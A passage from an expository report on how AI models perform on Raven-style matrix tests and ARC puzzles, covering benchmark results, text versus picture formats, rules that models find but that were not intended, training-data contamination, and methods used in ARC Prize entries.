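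Counting is unlikely to be the explanation, because GPT-4 was right all nine times when Lewis and Mitchell asked it where the blank was in a simple matrix. A more plausible cause is that these models write text from left to right. They can continue the pattern when the blank is in the last cell, but if it is anywhere else they have to go back and use the cells that come after it.

GPT-4 may still have had some grasp of the rules. It solved 48% of problems without answer options, far better than guessing, and replacing digits with symbols hardly changed its performance, which suggests that it was not just reciting familiar number sequences. The symbol version had to leave out progressions, because symbols have no natural order. Lewis and Mitchell told the models to answer as briefly as possible, which left no room to work through the problem. Both models date from 2023, and newer ones that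 reason at length before answering may not have this weakness.

Hodel and West made a broader objection that applies to any model. Adults would outscore children on these tests, but nobody would conclude that children cannot reason about new problems. By the same logic, they argued, a machine doing better or worse than people is not evidence for or against that ability. This goes too far if the test is a valid measure in both people and machines, because a higher score would then mean more of the ability. However, the moved blank casts doubt on whether the test is valid in both.

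### Longer and noisier matrices

By early 2025, models trained to reason step by step did well on ordinary matrix problems presented as text. Giacomo Camposampiero and colleagues tested two of them, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, on I-RAVEN problems converted to text, then on a harder set called I-RAVEN-X, which has ten cells per row instead of three and features that can take many more values.

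The researchers also made the descriptions uncertain, as if the solver could not see the figures clearly. A cell might list several sizes, with a probability for each, instead of one definite size. They also added random features unrelated to the answer.

| | I-RAVEN | I-RAVEN-X with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 86.6% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.6% | 23.2% |
| ARLC, a program designed for such matrices | 98.6% | 88.0% |

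The two language models' accuracy fell most of the way to chance, although o3-mini wrote 3.4 times as much reasoning. ARLC's score shows that the noisy problems still contained enough information to be solved. There is no human score for comparison, and people might also do badly with rows of ten cells and lists of probabilities. The drop is therefore evidence that the models' success on the easier set was fragile, but not that people reason better. Both models are also well behind those of late 2026.

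### Vision models on pictures of matrices

Most people take matrix tests as pictures, and AI models did very badly on pictures until recently. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, gave six models from 2024 or earlier an adapted version of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. On its matrix problems, five of them, including GPT-4o, scored at the 0.1th percentile of the human norms, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored at the 25th. The same models mostly scored above the 98th percentile on verbal comprehension and working memory.

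The researchers then wrote 45 new matrix-style problems with five options each. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 29% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro 62% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 80%. The researchers did not give these problems to people.

*VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) is a more recent comparison that includes people. Their test has 141 matrix problems made of abstract figures and 146 made of pictures of real objects and scenes.

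| | Abstract matrices | Matrices of real objects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium reasoning effort | 85% | 80% |
| People | 88% | 97% |

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues conclude that every model remains below human performance. This is true of average scores over the whole test but less certain for matrices. The human scores come from 20 people working without a time limit. Two people answered each question, which gave 60 answers for each kind of matrix problem. The 95% confidence interval for their 88% score is about 78% to 94%, which includes both of GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. Even on matrices of real objects, the gap between people and Gemini 3.1 Pro could be due to chance.

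Each model was tested only once, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved just seven fewer problems at the higher reasoning setting, so its lower score is not evidence that more reasoning hurts performance. The study covered 21 models but did not include newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra.

Near-human scores on matrices did not extend to the rest of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 45% to 50% on abstract problems about three-dimensional objects, compared with 85% for people. Psychologists can use a person's matrix score to predict how well they will do on other reasoning tests, but a prediction made this way for GPT-5.6 Sol would have been badly wrong.

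Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also tried to separate errors in perception from errors in reasoning. They had models describe 209 of the real-object puzzles, nearly half of which were matrices, before solving them. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol described about 85% correctly, but still got 9% and 12% of those wrong, respectively. Poor vision therefore does not seem to explain all of their mistakes, although a model's written description may not match what it used to choose its answer.

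### What text leaves out

Text matrices avoid the problem of poor vision, but they also remove part of the task by supplying the objects and usually the features. Someone looking at a picture has to separate overlapping figures into objects and decide which features matter before finding the rules. Webb and colleagues acknowledged that the digits they gave GPT-3 were already separated. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) therefore describes the digit matrices as only "arguably" preserving the demands of fluid reasoning.

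Whether replacing pictures with digits removes what people find hard depends on the people and the problem. Webb and colleagues found that students made errors on digit matrices at about the same rate as a different group had on Raven's pictures, and that error rates varied similarly across problem types. If separating the figures were a major difficulty for people, the digits should have been easier. Carpenter and colleagues' programs also matched students' scores without processing any images.

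But choosing the right features takes more than eyesight. Fox and Mitchum attributed the rise in Raven scores across generations to people becoming better at representing figures abstractly. A list of features supplies that representation to every solver. Most text versions also leave out irrelevant features, which lowered the score of Barrett and colleagues' network. I-RAVEN-X put some back, but it also added longer rows and uncertain values, so the effect of the irrelevant features alone can't be determined from its results.

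Text can also make matrices harder for people. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, groups of nine people solved 43% to 44% of matrices built from strings of characters, about half the human score on RAVEN's pictures. Models, by contrast, did better on text than on pictures. The researchers argue that both versions measure the same ability because fluid intelligence is by definition independent of format, but a definition cannot show that a particular test measures the ability. The text and picture versions also used different problems, which may have differed in difficulty.

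The form of the answer mattered as well. On the same text problems, the models' scores changed when they had to write an answer instead of choosing one:

| | Choosing from eight options | Writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 69% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 61% |

GPT-5 went from last to first. All three models scored above the human average on multiple choice, but Claude Sonnet 4 scored below that average when writing the answer.

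Galatzer-Levy and colleagues made a cleaner comparison of text and pictures with a different kind of reasoning problem. They wrote 39 puzzles about balancing scales and gave models the same equations in both words and pictures. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 62% in words and 28% in pictures, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 90% and 69%. The researchers describe a lasting bias toward language, but the newest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed no gap on this task, solving 97% in both formats. Researchers have less reason to convert tests to text for models like that, and scores are easier to compare when people and machines get the same pictures.

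### Published problems in the training data

Raven's problems have been in print since 1938, and explanations of how to solve them are easy to find online, so a model may have been trained on the exact problems. A model tested on newly written problems may still have been trained on similar ones or on descriptions of the rules.

Five of six models scored near the bottom on the matrix problems of the Wechsler scale, even though it is one of the most widely used intelligence tests. Any memorized answers evidently did not prevent the low scores, so even exact copies of test problems may not help a model that cannot use them.

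Familiar rules are harder to exclude than familiar problems. The digit matrices were new in 2022, but their rules (constants, progressions and sets of three) had been in the research literature since 1990. Some of VRIQ's abstract problems come from public aptitude and civil-service exams. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues changed details such as the shapes or their number but kept the rules, and they warn that models may have trained on the originals. They wrote the real-object problems for the test. Most models did better on those than on the abstract ones, the opposite of what memorization would produce, but people also found them easier.

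People improve greatly after a short lesson on matrix rules. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* tested ten models and found that hints about which patterns to look for made no significant difference to their performance on average, with either text or pictures. The paper concludes that the models' difficulty lies in reasoning, not in knowing which patterns to consider. If so, the models resemble people who have already had the lesson, and comparing them with untaught people gives the models an advantage. The comparison with people is loose, however, because the hints may have been less useful than a video with worked examples.

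Barrett and colleagues could properly test whether their network handled new rules because they controlled all of its training data. Outsiders don't control a commercial language model's training data, so they can only write problems with rules that are unlikely to be in it. This is difficult because matrix problems reuse a small set of rules.

Across six models, scores on RAVEN's picture puzzles correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.99, so the true correlation could be anything from weak to nearly perfect.

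## Whether AI systems find the intended rule in ARC puzzles

A correct grid is limited evidence of how a solver got it, because different rules can give the same answer. Suppose each input in a puzzle is a row of three coloured cells and the output is the middle one. Language models usually receive the colours as digits, with 1 for blue, 2 for red and so on:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | blue, red, green (1 2 3) | red (2) |
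| Example 2 | red, yellow, magenta (2 4 6) | yellow (4) |
| Test grid A | blue, green, grey (1 3 5) | green (3) |
| Test grid B | grey, blue, green (5 1 3) | blue (1) |

A model could use the rule "give the second-smallest number". It fits both examples and gives the right answer for grid A, but for grid B it gives green instead of blue. If the puzzle had only grid A, a model using this rule would get the same score as one using the intended rule.

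An AI system may answer an ARC puzzle without forming a rule. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) divides ARC systems into those that work out a rule and apply it (induction) and those that predict the output grid directly (transduction). It cites an experiment in which researchers trained both kinds on the same problems. The inductive models did better at precise computation and at combining several concepts, while the transductive models did better at fuzzier visual patterns.

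### ConceptARC

Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell designed ConceptARC in 2023 to make shortcuts less useful. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* describes ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", with three test grids per puzzle. In one puzzle about sameness, the solver keeps only the objects with the same shape. In another, the solver keeps lines that run in the same direction, and in a third, the solver checks whether two halves of a grid match. A shortcut might work on one puzzle about a concept but is unlikely to work on all ten.

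The puzzles are deliberately easier than most of ARC. With three attempts per test grid, the results in 2023 were:

| | Test grids solved |
|---|---|
| People | 91% |
| Winning program from the 2020 ARC competition | 52% |
| Second-place program | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 19% |

The human figure comes from 415 people. The researchers excluded another 67 who failed very simple puzzles or wrote meaningless explanations, and excluding them probably raised the average. Each person saw only one test grid from any puzzle, so the result does not show how often someone who solves one grid would also solve the other two.

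GPT-4's low score was partly due to its instructions. In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) gave it fuller instructions and a solved example, and its score rose to 33%. On the 48 simplest puzzles, people scored 95%, GPT-4 scored 69%, and a version of GPT-4 that received pictures scored about 25%. The picture version sometimes stated a wrong rule but described the right grid, and sometimes stated the right rule but described a wrong grid.

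### Asking for the rule

A later study, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on the 480 ConceptARC test grids. The models had one attempt at each grid and had to write the rule along with the answer. The human rules came from the original ConceptARC experiment, in which people described their solution after getting a grid right.

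The researchers sorted the rules into three groups. In one puzzle, for example, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects:

- **Intended:** Claude's rule was to remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions.
- **Unintended:** Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two. This fits every example but has nothing to do with top and bottom.
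- **Wrong:** o3's rule was to remove all the smallest objects, which does not fit every example.

In a check on 192 rules, pairs of graders agreed about 85% of the time. Here are the results for digits, with the models set to medium reasoning effort and able to run Python code:

| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
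| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People (using pictures) | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

The last four columns are percentages of the correct grids. The human score is lower than the original 91% because it counts only first attempts.

o3 solved slightly more grids than people, but 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. The researchers put the human figure at about 7%. It rises to 9% if we leave out answers with unclear or missing rules, and would be 26%, almost the same as o3's, if all of those rules were unintended or wrong. That is unlikely, but the unclear and missing rules make the size of the gap uncertain.

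People saw coloured pictures rather than digits, so they could not use the colour numbers. The researchers acknowledge that people might take some of the same shortcuts if they received digits, which nobody has tested. But many of the models' shortcuts did not involve colour numbers. In one puzzle with overlapping shapes, Claude found the bottom shape by looking for the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. This worked on every grid in the puzzle, but it would fail if the bottom shape were mostly visible.

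The models' rules also varied from run to run. When the researchers ran 48 of the test grids three times, each model's rule stayed in the same group across all three runs for only 54% to 56% of the grids. The overall percentages were stable, so the study is better evidence of how often a model finds intended rules than of whether it can find a particular one.

### Digits, pictures and tools

The models did far worse when they received pictures:

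| | Digits | Digits, with Python | Pictures | Pictures, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |

Python helped o3 with puzzles shown as pictures because o3 could use image-processing software to read the grid. On puzzles written as digits, more reasoning raised o3's score without Python from 68.3% at low effort to 77.1% at medium effort. More reasoning helped with pictures only when o3 could also run Python.

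Formatting errors lowered Claude's scores. If the researchers had accepted correct grids in the wrong format, Claude would have scored 72.5% when given the puzzles as digits and no access to Python, close to the human score of 73%.

Counting how often each model stated the intended rule, whether or not its grid was right, gives a different picture of their abilities:

| With Python | Digits: correct grid | Digits: intended rule | Pictures: correct grid | Pictures: intended rule |
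|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When the grids were given as digits, o3 and Gemini found the intended rule less often than their accuracy suggests. o3 was also much more accurate than Claude, although the two found the intended rule about equally often. When the grids were given as pictures, all three models found the rule more often than their accuracy suggests, because they often worked out what to do but then got the size of the grid wrong or put an object in slightly the wrong place.

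*Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) tests finding the rule separately from applying it. When models applied the rule to digits, they scored an average of 3.2 percentage points higher if they had found it from pictures rather than from digits. Applying the rule to pictures instead of digits lowered scores by an average of 15 points. Pictures therefore seem to help models find a rule but make it harder to apply.

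Even with digits, accuracy depends on how much a model has to write. On puzzles about counting, where the answer is often a single short row, o3 scored 80% and people 61%. On puzzles about removing stray cells, which require reproducing most of the input, o3 scored 47% and people 89%. Some of this gap comes from the answer format, because people could copy the input grid with a button and edit it, while the models had to write out every cell.

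### Replacing the digits

If a model has found a rule about objects and positions, it should not matter which symbols stand for the colours. The researchers behind *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* tested this on a newer model, GPT-5.2, by replacing each digit with a punctuation mark or other symbol. They ran each version twice:

| Public evaluation puzzles | Digits | Symbols |
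|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

Researchers who replaced the digits in the puzzles with symbols conclude that GPT-5.2 had become too dependent on the usual digits, probably through training on ARC puzzles. It may also have used numerical shortcuts that don't work with symbols. Or language models may read rows of punctuation less accurately than rows of digits, whatever they trained on. Reassigning the digits to different colours, so that 1 meant red and 2 meant blue, would help separate these explanations. Still, GPT-5.2 solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with symbols, so its success did not depend mainly on the digits.

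Developers can also prevent this kind of dependence. In *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models*, Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues (2026) built a small network whose design guarantees the same solution when the colours are swapped. Earlier networks of this type had to learn this consistency from many recoloured copies of the training puzzles.

### More test grids for each puzzle

A solver that has found the right rule should be able to apply it to any number of new grids. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates puzzles for ConceptARC's 16 concepts. They used it to make 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids, and checked them by hand.

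The best of the eight language models tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten grids in only 23%. It did best on puzzles about the centre of a grid (83%) and worst on those about counting (33%) and about same and different (36%).

The model could understand a rule and still fail the puzzle, because one wrong grid in ten is enough to fail, so the 23% doesn't measure the share of rules it understood. A person who knew every rule but had a 10% chance of a mistake on each grid would complete all ten 35% of the time. If the model had an independent 63% chance of getting each grid right, it would complete all ten about 1% of the time. Its results therefore suggest that it had a reliable rule for some puzzles and a rule that worked on only some of the grids for others. Mondorf and colleagues did not test people, so their study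 can't show whether people would be more consistent.

A smaller system shows a similar pattern on the original ConceptARC. *BDH-CQ* (2026) reports that the system solved 77.9% of the test grids but solved all three grids in only 59.4% of the puzzles.

Having only three examples may be part of the problem, since extra examples rule out more of the partial rules that a solver might otherwise settle on. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on only the examples in their puzzles. With three examples per puzzle, it solved all ten test grids in 2% of the puzzles. With 24, it did so in 58%, more than any of the language models managed with three.

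The researchers also examined the models' internal representations. In Qwen3.5-27B, these tended to be similar for puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects. A puzzle's representation was closer to that of a puzzle with the same operation than to that of a puzzle with a different one up to 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Similar-looking grids explained only a little of this. The model therefore represents something more general than individual grids, although the researchers have not shown that it uses this information to solve the puzzles.

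### Using the same rule in other ways

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested whether models could do more with a rule than fill in a grid. After seeing a puzzle's examples, a model had to complete five other tasks. For the sliding-cells puzzle, it would have to:

- write a program that moves the cells in any such grid;
- judge which of five new pairs of grids follow the rule;
- make up a new pair that follows it;
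- repair a pair in which, say, one cell has stopped too early;
- look at an output and work out a possible input.

The researchers used the 400 public training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, which some of the models had probably trained on.

| | Correct grid | All five other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84–89% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84–89% | 47% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 38% |
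| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 21% |

Kimi K2.5 scored lowest on ordinary ARC puzzles but did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the five tasks. On 50 new puzzles the researchers made by hand, no model passed all five tasks more than 8% of the time.

Much of the drop comes from requiring five successes. A model with an independent 90% chance on each task would pass all five only 59% of the time. Beger and colleagues checked this with 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed all five tasks. GPT-5.4 failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given the five different tasks again, and in 20.2% when given a single task five times. Most of these failures therefore look like ordinary unreliability, and only a few depend on using the rule in a new way.

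The researchers also found that models contradicted their own rules. When a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong, its answer to that task agreed with the program only 21% of the time. Some disagreement is almost inevitable, since a correct program will usually conflict with a wrong answer. But the result shows that most of these mistakes did not come from consistently applying a different rule.

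There is no human score for the five tasks. Beger and colleagues expect a person who has learned a rule to be able to use it in all five. That seems plausible for judging and repairing grids, but less so for writing a program, since many people who can solve ARC puzzles cannot code.

### Whether the earlier gaps remain

The large human lead on ConceptARC in 2023 had disappeared by 2025, at least when models received the grids as digits. The models that Beger and colleagues tested in 2026 still often produced a correct grid without being able to use the rule reliably. Without human results, it is unclear how much models differ from people in this respect. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra.

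The very low scores on pictures are probably out of date. They come from 2025 models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has since done equally well on balance-scale puzzles whether they were given in words or pictures. That is only indirect evidence, because drawing an exact grid requires more precise vision than reading a scale.

### The case for plain accuracy

People also settle on rules that the designers did not intend. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong answers to ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. They started with a program for the correct rule, had a language model suggest small changes, and kept the changed programs that reproduced a person's wrong answer exactly. They found such programs for about half of the human errors they analysed.

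In one puzzle, the solver must colour the odd shape red and the others blue. The most common mistake matched a program that colours the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third. Among the human errors that the method could reproduce, about 21% matched a rule that fitted some of the examples, and 2% matched one that fitted all of them. The programs that matched errors also tended to be simpler than the correct ones. LeGris and colleagues suggest that people often stop looking once a rule seems good enough.

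One study of two AI models found that their mistakes were similar to people's. Statistical classifiers could barely distinguish Qwen3.5-27B's errors from human ones, whereas earlier research found that systems built on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made different errors from people. But different puzzles were still hard for people and for the newer models, and the correlation between their success rates was only 0.30 to 0.34. The study covers only wrong answers, so it does not measure how often people get a grid right with an unintended rule.

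A person who has just solved a puzzle may describe a neater rule than the one they used, and a model's stated rule may not reflect how it produced its grid. In the 2025 study, the models' rules matched their grids in at least 92% of cases when they received the puzzles as digits. This makes the rules more believable, but a model could still produce a grid by another method and then write a rule that describes it.

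It is also debatable whether an unintended rule is a mistake. A few examples can never rule out every alternative, and the designers choose the intended rule based on what people find natural. An unusual rule that works on every new grid is a problem only if the system is supposed to solve puzzles the way people do.

Plain accuracy also catches many of the rules that don't work. Recalculating o3's results with digits and Python from the published percentages gives these numbers of grids:

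| o3's stated rule | Right grid | Wrong grid | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 264 | 11 | 96% |
| Unintended | 76 | 61 | 55% |
| Wrong | 23 | 42 | 35% |

When o3 produced the intended rule, it almost always got the grid right, but when it produced an unintended rule, it got nearly half of the grids wrong. Adding varied test grids to each puzzle would expose more unintended rules without anyone having to judge an explanation, and people could take the same test.

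## AI scores on the static ARC puzzles and the training behind them

AI systems passed the average human score on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024 and reached the human average on ARC-AGI-2 about a year later. Most of these systems had some preparation for the puzzles. Developers trained some of them on thousands of similar puzzles, and the general training data of some commercial models probably included the public ones. Researchers therefore disagree about whether the high scores reflect fluid reasoning or a practised skill.

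### From program search to o3

The first successful ARC programs worked by search. A programmer wrote a library of grid operations, such as cropping, mirroring and filling in enclosed areas, and the program tried sequences of them until one turned every example input into its output. With 100 operations, there are a million sequences of three and ten billion sequences of five, so this method runs out of time on puzzles with complicated rules. The best of these programs solved 20% of the private puzzles in 2020. People average about 60% on the public evaluation puzzles with two attempts.

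Scores were still well below that in 2024. ARC Prize (2024) reports that the top score rose from 33% to 55.5% during that year's contest, which limited entrants' systems to a small computing budget. Scores on a separate leaderboard rose about as much, even though its entrants could use large commercial language models and 1,000 times the budget.

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced a much higher score of 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles, achieved by o3-preview, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* calls this result a major turning point. With about 172 times as much computing power, the model scored 87.5%. Both scores were well above the human average but below the 97% and 98% scored by the two people who tried the private puzzles. OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public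 training puzzles, so the format was familiar to it. ARC Prize first estimated that the 75.7% run cost about $20 per puzzle and later raised its estimate to $200.

### Passing the human average on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 was much harder for AI systems, and the best ones reached the human average only at the end of 2025. These are some of the main results since then:

| Date | System | Puzzles | Score |
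|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | NVARC, winner of the 2025 contest | private | 24.0% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | semi-private | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with software by the company Poetiq | semi-private | 54% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | semi-private | 54.2% |
| February 2026 | A solver that compares whole records of reasoning | semi-private | 72.9% |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen's system | private | 91.25% |

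The two systems that scored 54% were just above the lowest estimate of the human average, 53%, but below the more likely figure of about 60%. With only 120 puzzles, a score of 54% has a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 63%, so their true accuracy could be above or below the human average. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reported a score of 72.9%, which has an interval of about 64% to 80% and is a safer marker of when AI passed the human average. Google's Gemini Deep Think later reached 85%.

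ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set entrants a target of 85% on the private puzzles. Four teams passed it, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), a news report on the results that the foundation released on 4 December 2026. Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, or 109.5 of the 120 puzzles. A half is possible because systems get partial credit on puzzles with more than one test grid. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes Chen as the first winner of an ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

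The conditions make this result more convincing than the commercial ones. Under ARC Prize's rules, systems run without internet access, so they cannot use a commercial model, and prizewinners must publish their code. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) reports that a system has up to 12 hours on four modest graphics processors to solve 240 hidden puzzles, which contain about 340 test grids. In that time, an open model called Qwen3.8-27B can write about 62,000 tokens, or word fragments, per grid, enough for only one long attempt.

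The private puzzles are also better protected than the semi-private ones. Chollet and colleagues warn that the semi-private puzzles could have leaked, because testing commercial models means sending the puzzles to the companies that run them. During the contest, entrants saw only their semi-private scores, so they could not adjust their systems to the private set.

Chen's score is far above every estimate of the human average on ARC-AGI-2, but no score for a strong human solver has been published, so it is unknown whether Chen's system beats one. On ARC-AGI-1, the near-perfect scores of two people provide a clearer standard for comparison. The Decoder described both static tests as "effectively saturated" in March 2026, meaning that scores had little room left to rise, but a system had not necessarily beaten those two people.

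### How systems prepare for the puzzles

The main methods differ in how much a system learns before the test and how much it learns from the puzzle in front of it:

| Method | Learned before the test | Learned during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Training on synthetic puzzles | the format, common concepts and ways to combine them | nothing, unless test-time training follows |
| Test-time training | usually the same | changes to the model's weights that suit one puzzle |
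| Guess-and-check refinement | whatever the language model's general training covered | a program or written rule for one puzzle |
| Small networks trained only on ARC | from nothing to all the public puzzles | varies, from small adjustments to everything |

ARC-AGI-2 has only 1,000 public training puzzles, too few to train a large network well, so developers generate synthetic ones. The chip maker NVIDIA says its NVARC team decided that long reasoning would not fit within the contest's time limit. The team instead used language models beforehand to break puzzles into concepts and build new puzzles in stages. For example, a generator might combine sliding cells with counting to make a puzzle in which the number of blue cells determines how far a red one slides. The team then trained smaller, faster models on the new puzzles. The ARChitects (2025), who came second that year, also credit part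 of their improvement to more puzzle data and longer training.

**Test-time training.** Even a well-prepared model has to work out the rule of each new puzzle. Test-time training adjusts the model's weights using the puzzle's own examples. If a puzzle has three examples, the software hides the output of the first and trains the model to predict it from the other two, then does the same with the second and third. Rotating and mirroring every grid gives eight versions of the puzzle, so three practice problems become 24, and swapping colours gives many more. The model then predicts the output for the real test grid. The ARChitects run this training separately for each puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a version that needs less computation because it trains only a small number of added weights.

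Test-time training can raise scores substantially. N8python's *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints* reports that a network with 50 million parameters solved 9% of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation puzzles with a single direct answer. The score rose to 47.75% with test-time training, two guesses and a choice among 128 candidate answers to altered versions of each puzzle. Some of that increase comes from the extra guess and the candidates rather than the training. In 2024, researchers from MIT and Cornell used test-time training to reach 47.5% on the semi-private puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

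In **guess-and-check refinement**, a language model proposes a rule, as a computer program or in words, and software tests it on the examples. The model's weights don't change. For the sliding-cells puzzle, the first rule might be that coloured cells fall. It reproduces two examples but fails on the third, so the software shows the model the error and prompts it for a better rule. This repeats until a rule reproduces every example, though that rule can still be wrong about the test grid.

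Jeremy Berman used a form of this in 2024. In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, he calls language models "bad at generalizing" but wonders whether they already have the understanding they need and would show it with enough prodding. Poetiq's later results partly support that idea. Its refinement software raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% (ARC Prize, 2025) without changing what the model had learned in training.

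**Small networks.** A few researchers train tiny networks only on ARC. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial language model, and improves its draft answer up to 16 times. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Its training takes far too long for the contest, where the time limit allows only about 1% as many training examples, according to figures in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025). That paper therefore proposes training the network on public puzzles in advance and adapting it during the test.

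CompressARC has no pretraining. For each puzzle, it starts with random weights and searches for the shortest description of that puzzle's examples, which takes about 20 minutes. With 76,000 parameters, it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles.

Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a network that falls between these two. It also starts untrained, but it trains on the examples from all the public training and evaluation puzzles together, with the test answers hidden. Each puzzle has its own learned label, so the network can share concepts between puzzles without mixing up their rules. The whole run took an hour and a half.

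Some systems still use program search without any learning, too. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes one with hand-written detectors for core knowledge such as objects and movement. It solved 13.33% of the ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation puzzles, although ARC Prize had tried to remove every puzzle that brute-force search could solve. Combined with NVARC, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, more than either system alone, so the two seem to solve partly different puzzles.

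### Evidence that AI systems learned the puzzle family

ARC Prize found direct evidence that a commercial model, Gemini 3 Deep Think, was trained on ARC data. The foundation's tests present the grids as rows of digits, with instructions that mention neither ARC nor colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC does. Randomly choosing a different colour for each digit from a set of ten would get both right one time in 90, and nothing about the digit 6 suggests magenta.

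This is strong evidence that the model's training data included ARC puzzles, but knowing the colours does not reveal the rule of a hidden puzzle. ARC Prize says it cannot tell whether developers included the data deliberately. The public puzzles have been online since 2019, so developers could have included them by accident when training on web pages. The foundation is also unsure how much the exposure helps. GPT-5.2 lost about 14 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1 when researchers replaced the digits with symbols, but this gives only a rough idea of the effect.

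ARC Prize calls the problem "overfitting on knowledge". Hidden puzzles protect against ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes the training examples. They protect less well if they closely resemble the public puzzles, because a model that has learned the public ones thoroughly will have most of what it needs to solve the hidden ones. Vakde similarly observes that every concept in the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles.

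The Decoder writes that AI companies are tuning their systems to ARC's specific logic. One documented case is OpenAI's training of o3-preview on the public puzzles. The colour coding is much weaker evidence that Google deliberately tuned its systems.

ARC Prize also claims more broadly that AI reasoning is reliable only where a model's training covers the subject and something can check its answers. Static ARC puzzles meet both conditions, since models can train on the public puzzles and each puzzle's examples provide a way to check answers. ARC Prize also cites AI successes in mathematics and programming contests as support. But after a success, it is easy to say that the training must have covered the subject. A proper test would measure how much ARC-like material a model had seen and use that to predict its score.

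The claim implies that models should struggle with an unfamiliar format. Leading models scored below 1% on the ARC-AGI-3 games when the games were released, which is consistent with the claim. But the games also required exploration and had a harsher scoring rule, so the new format may not be the only cause.

### Evidence that they still work out new rules

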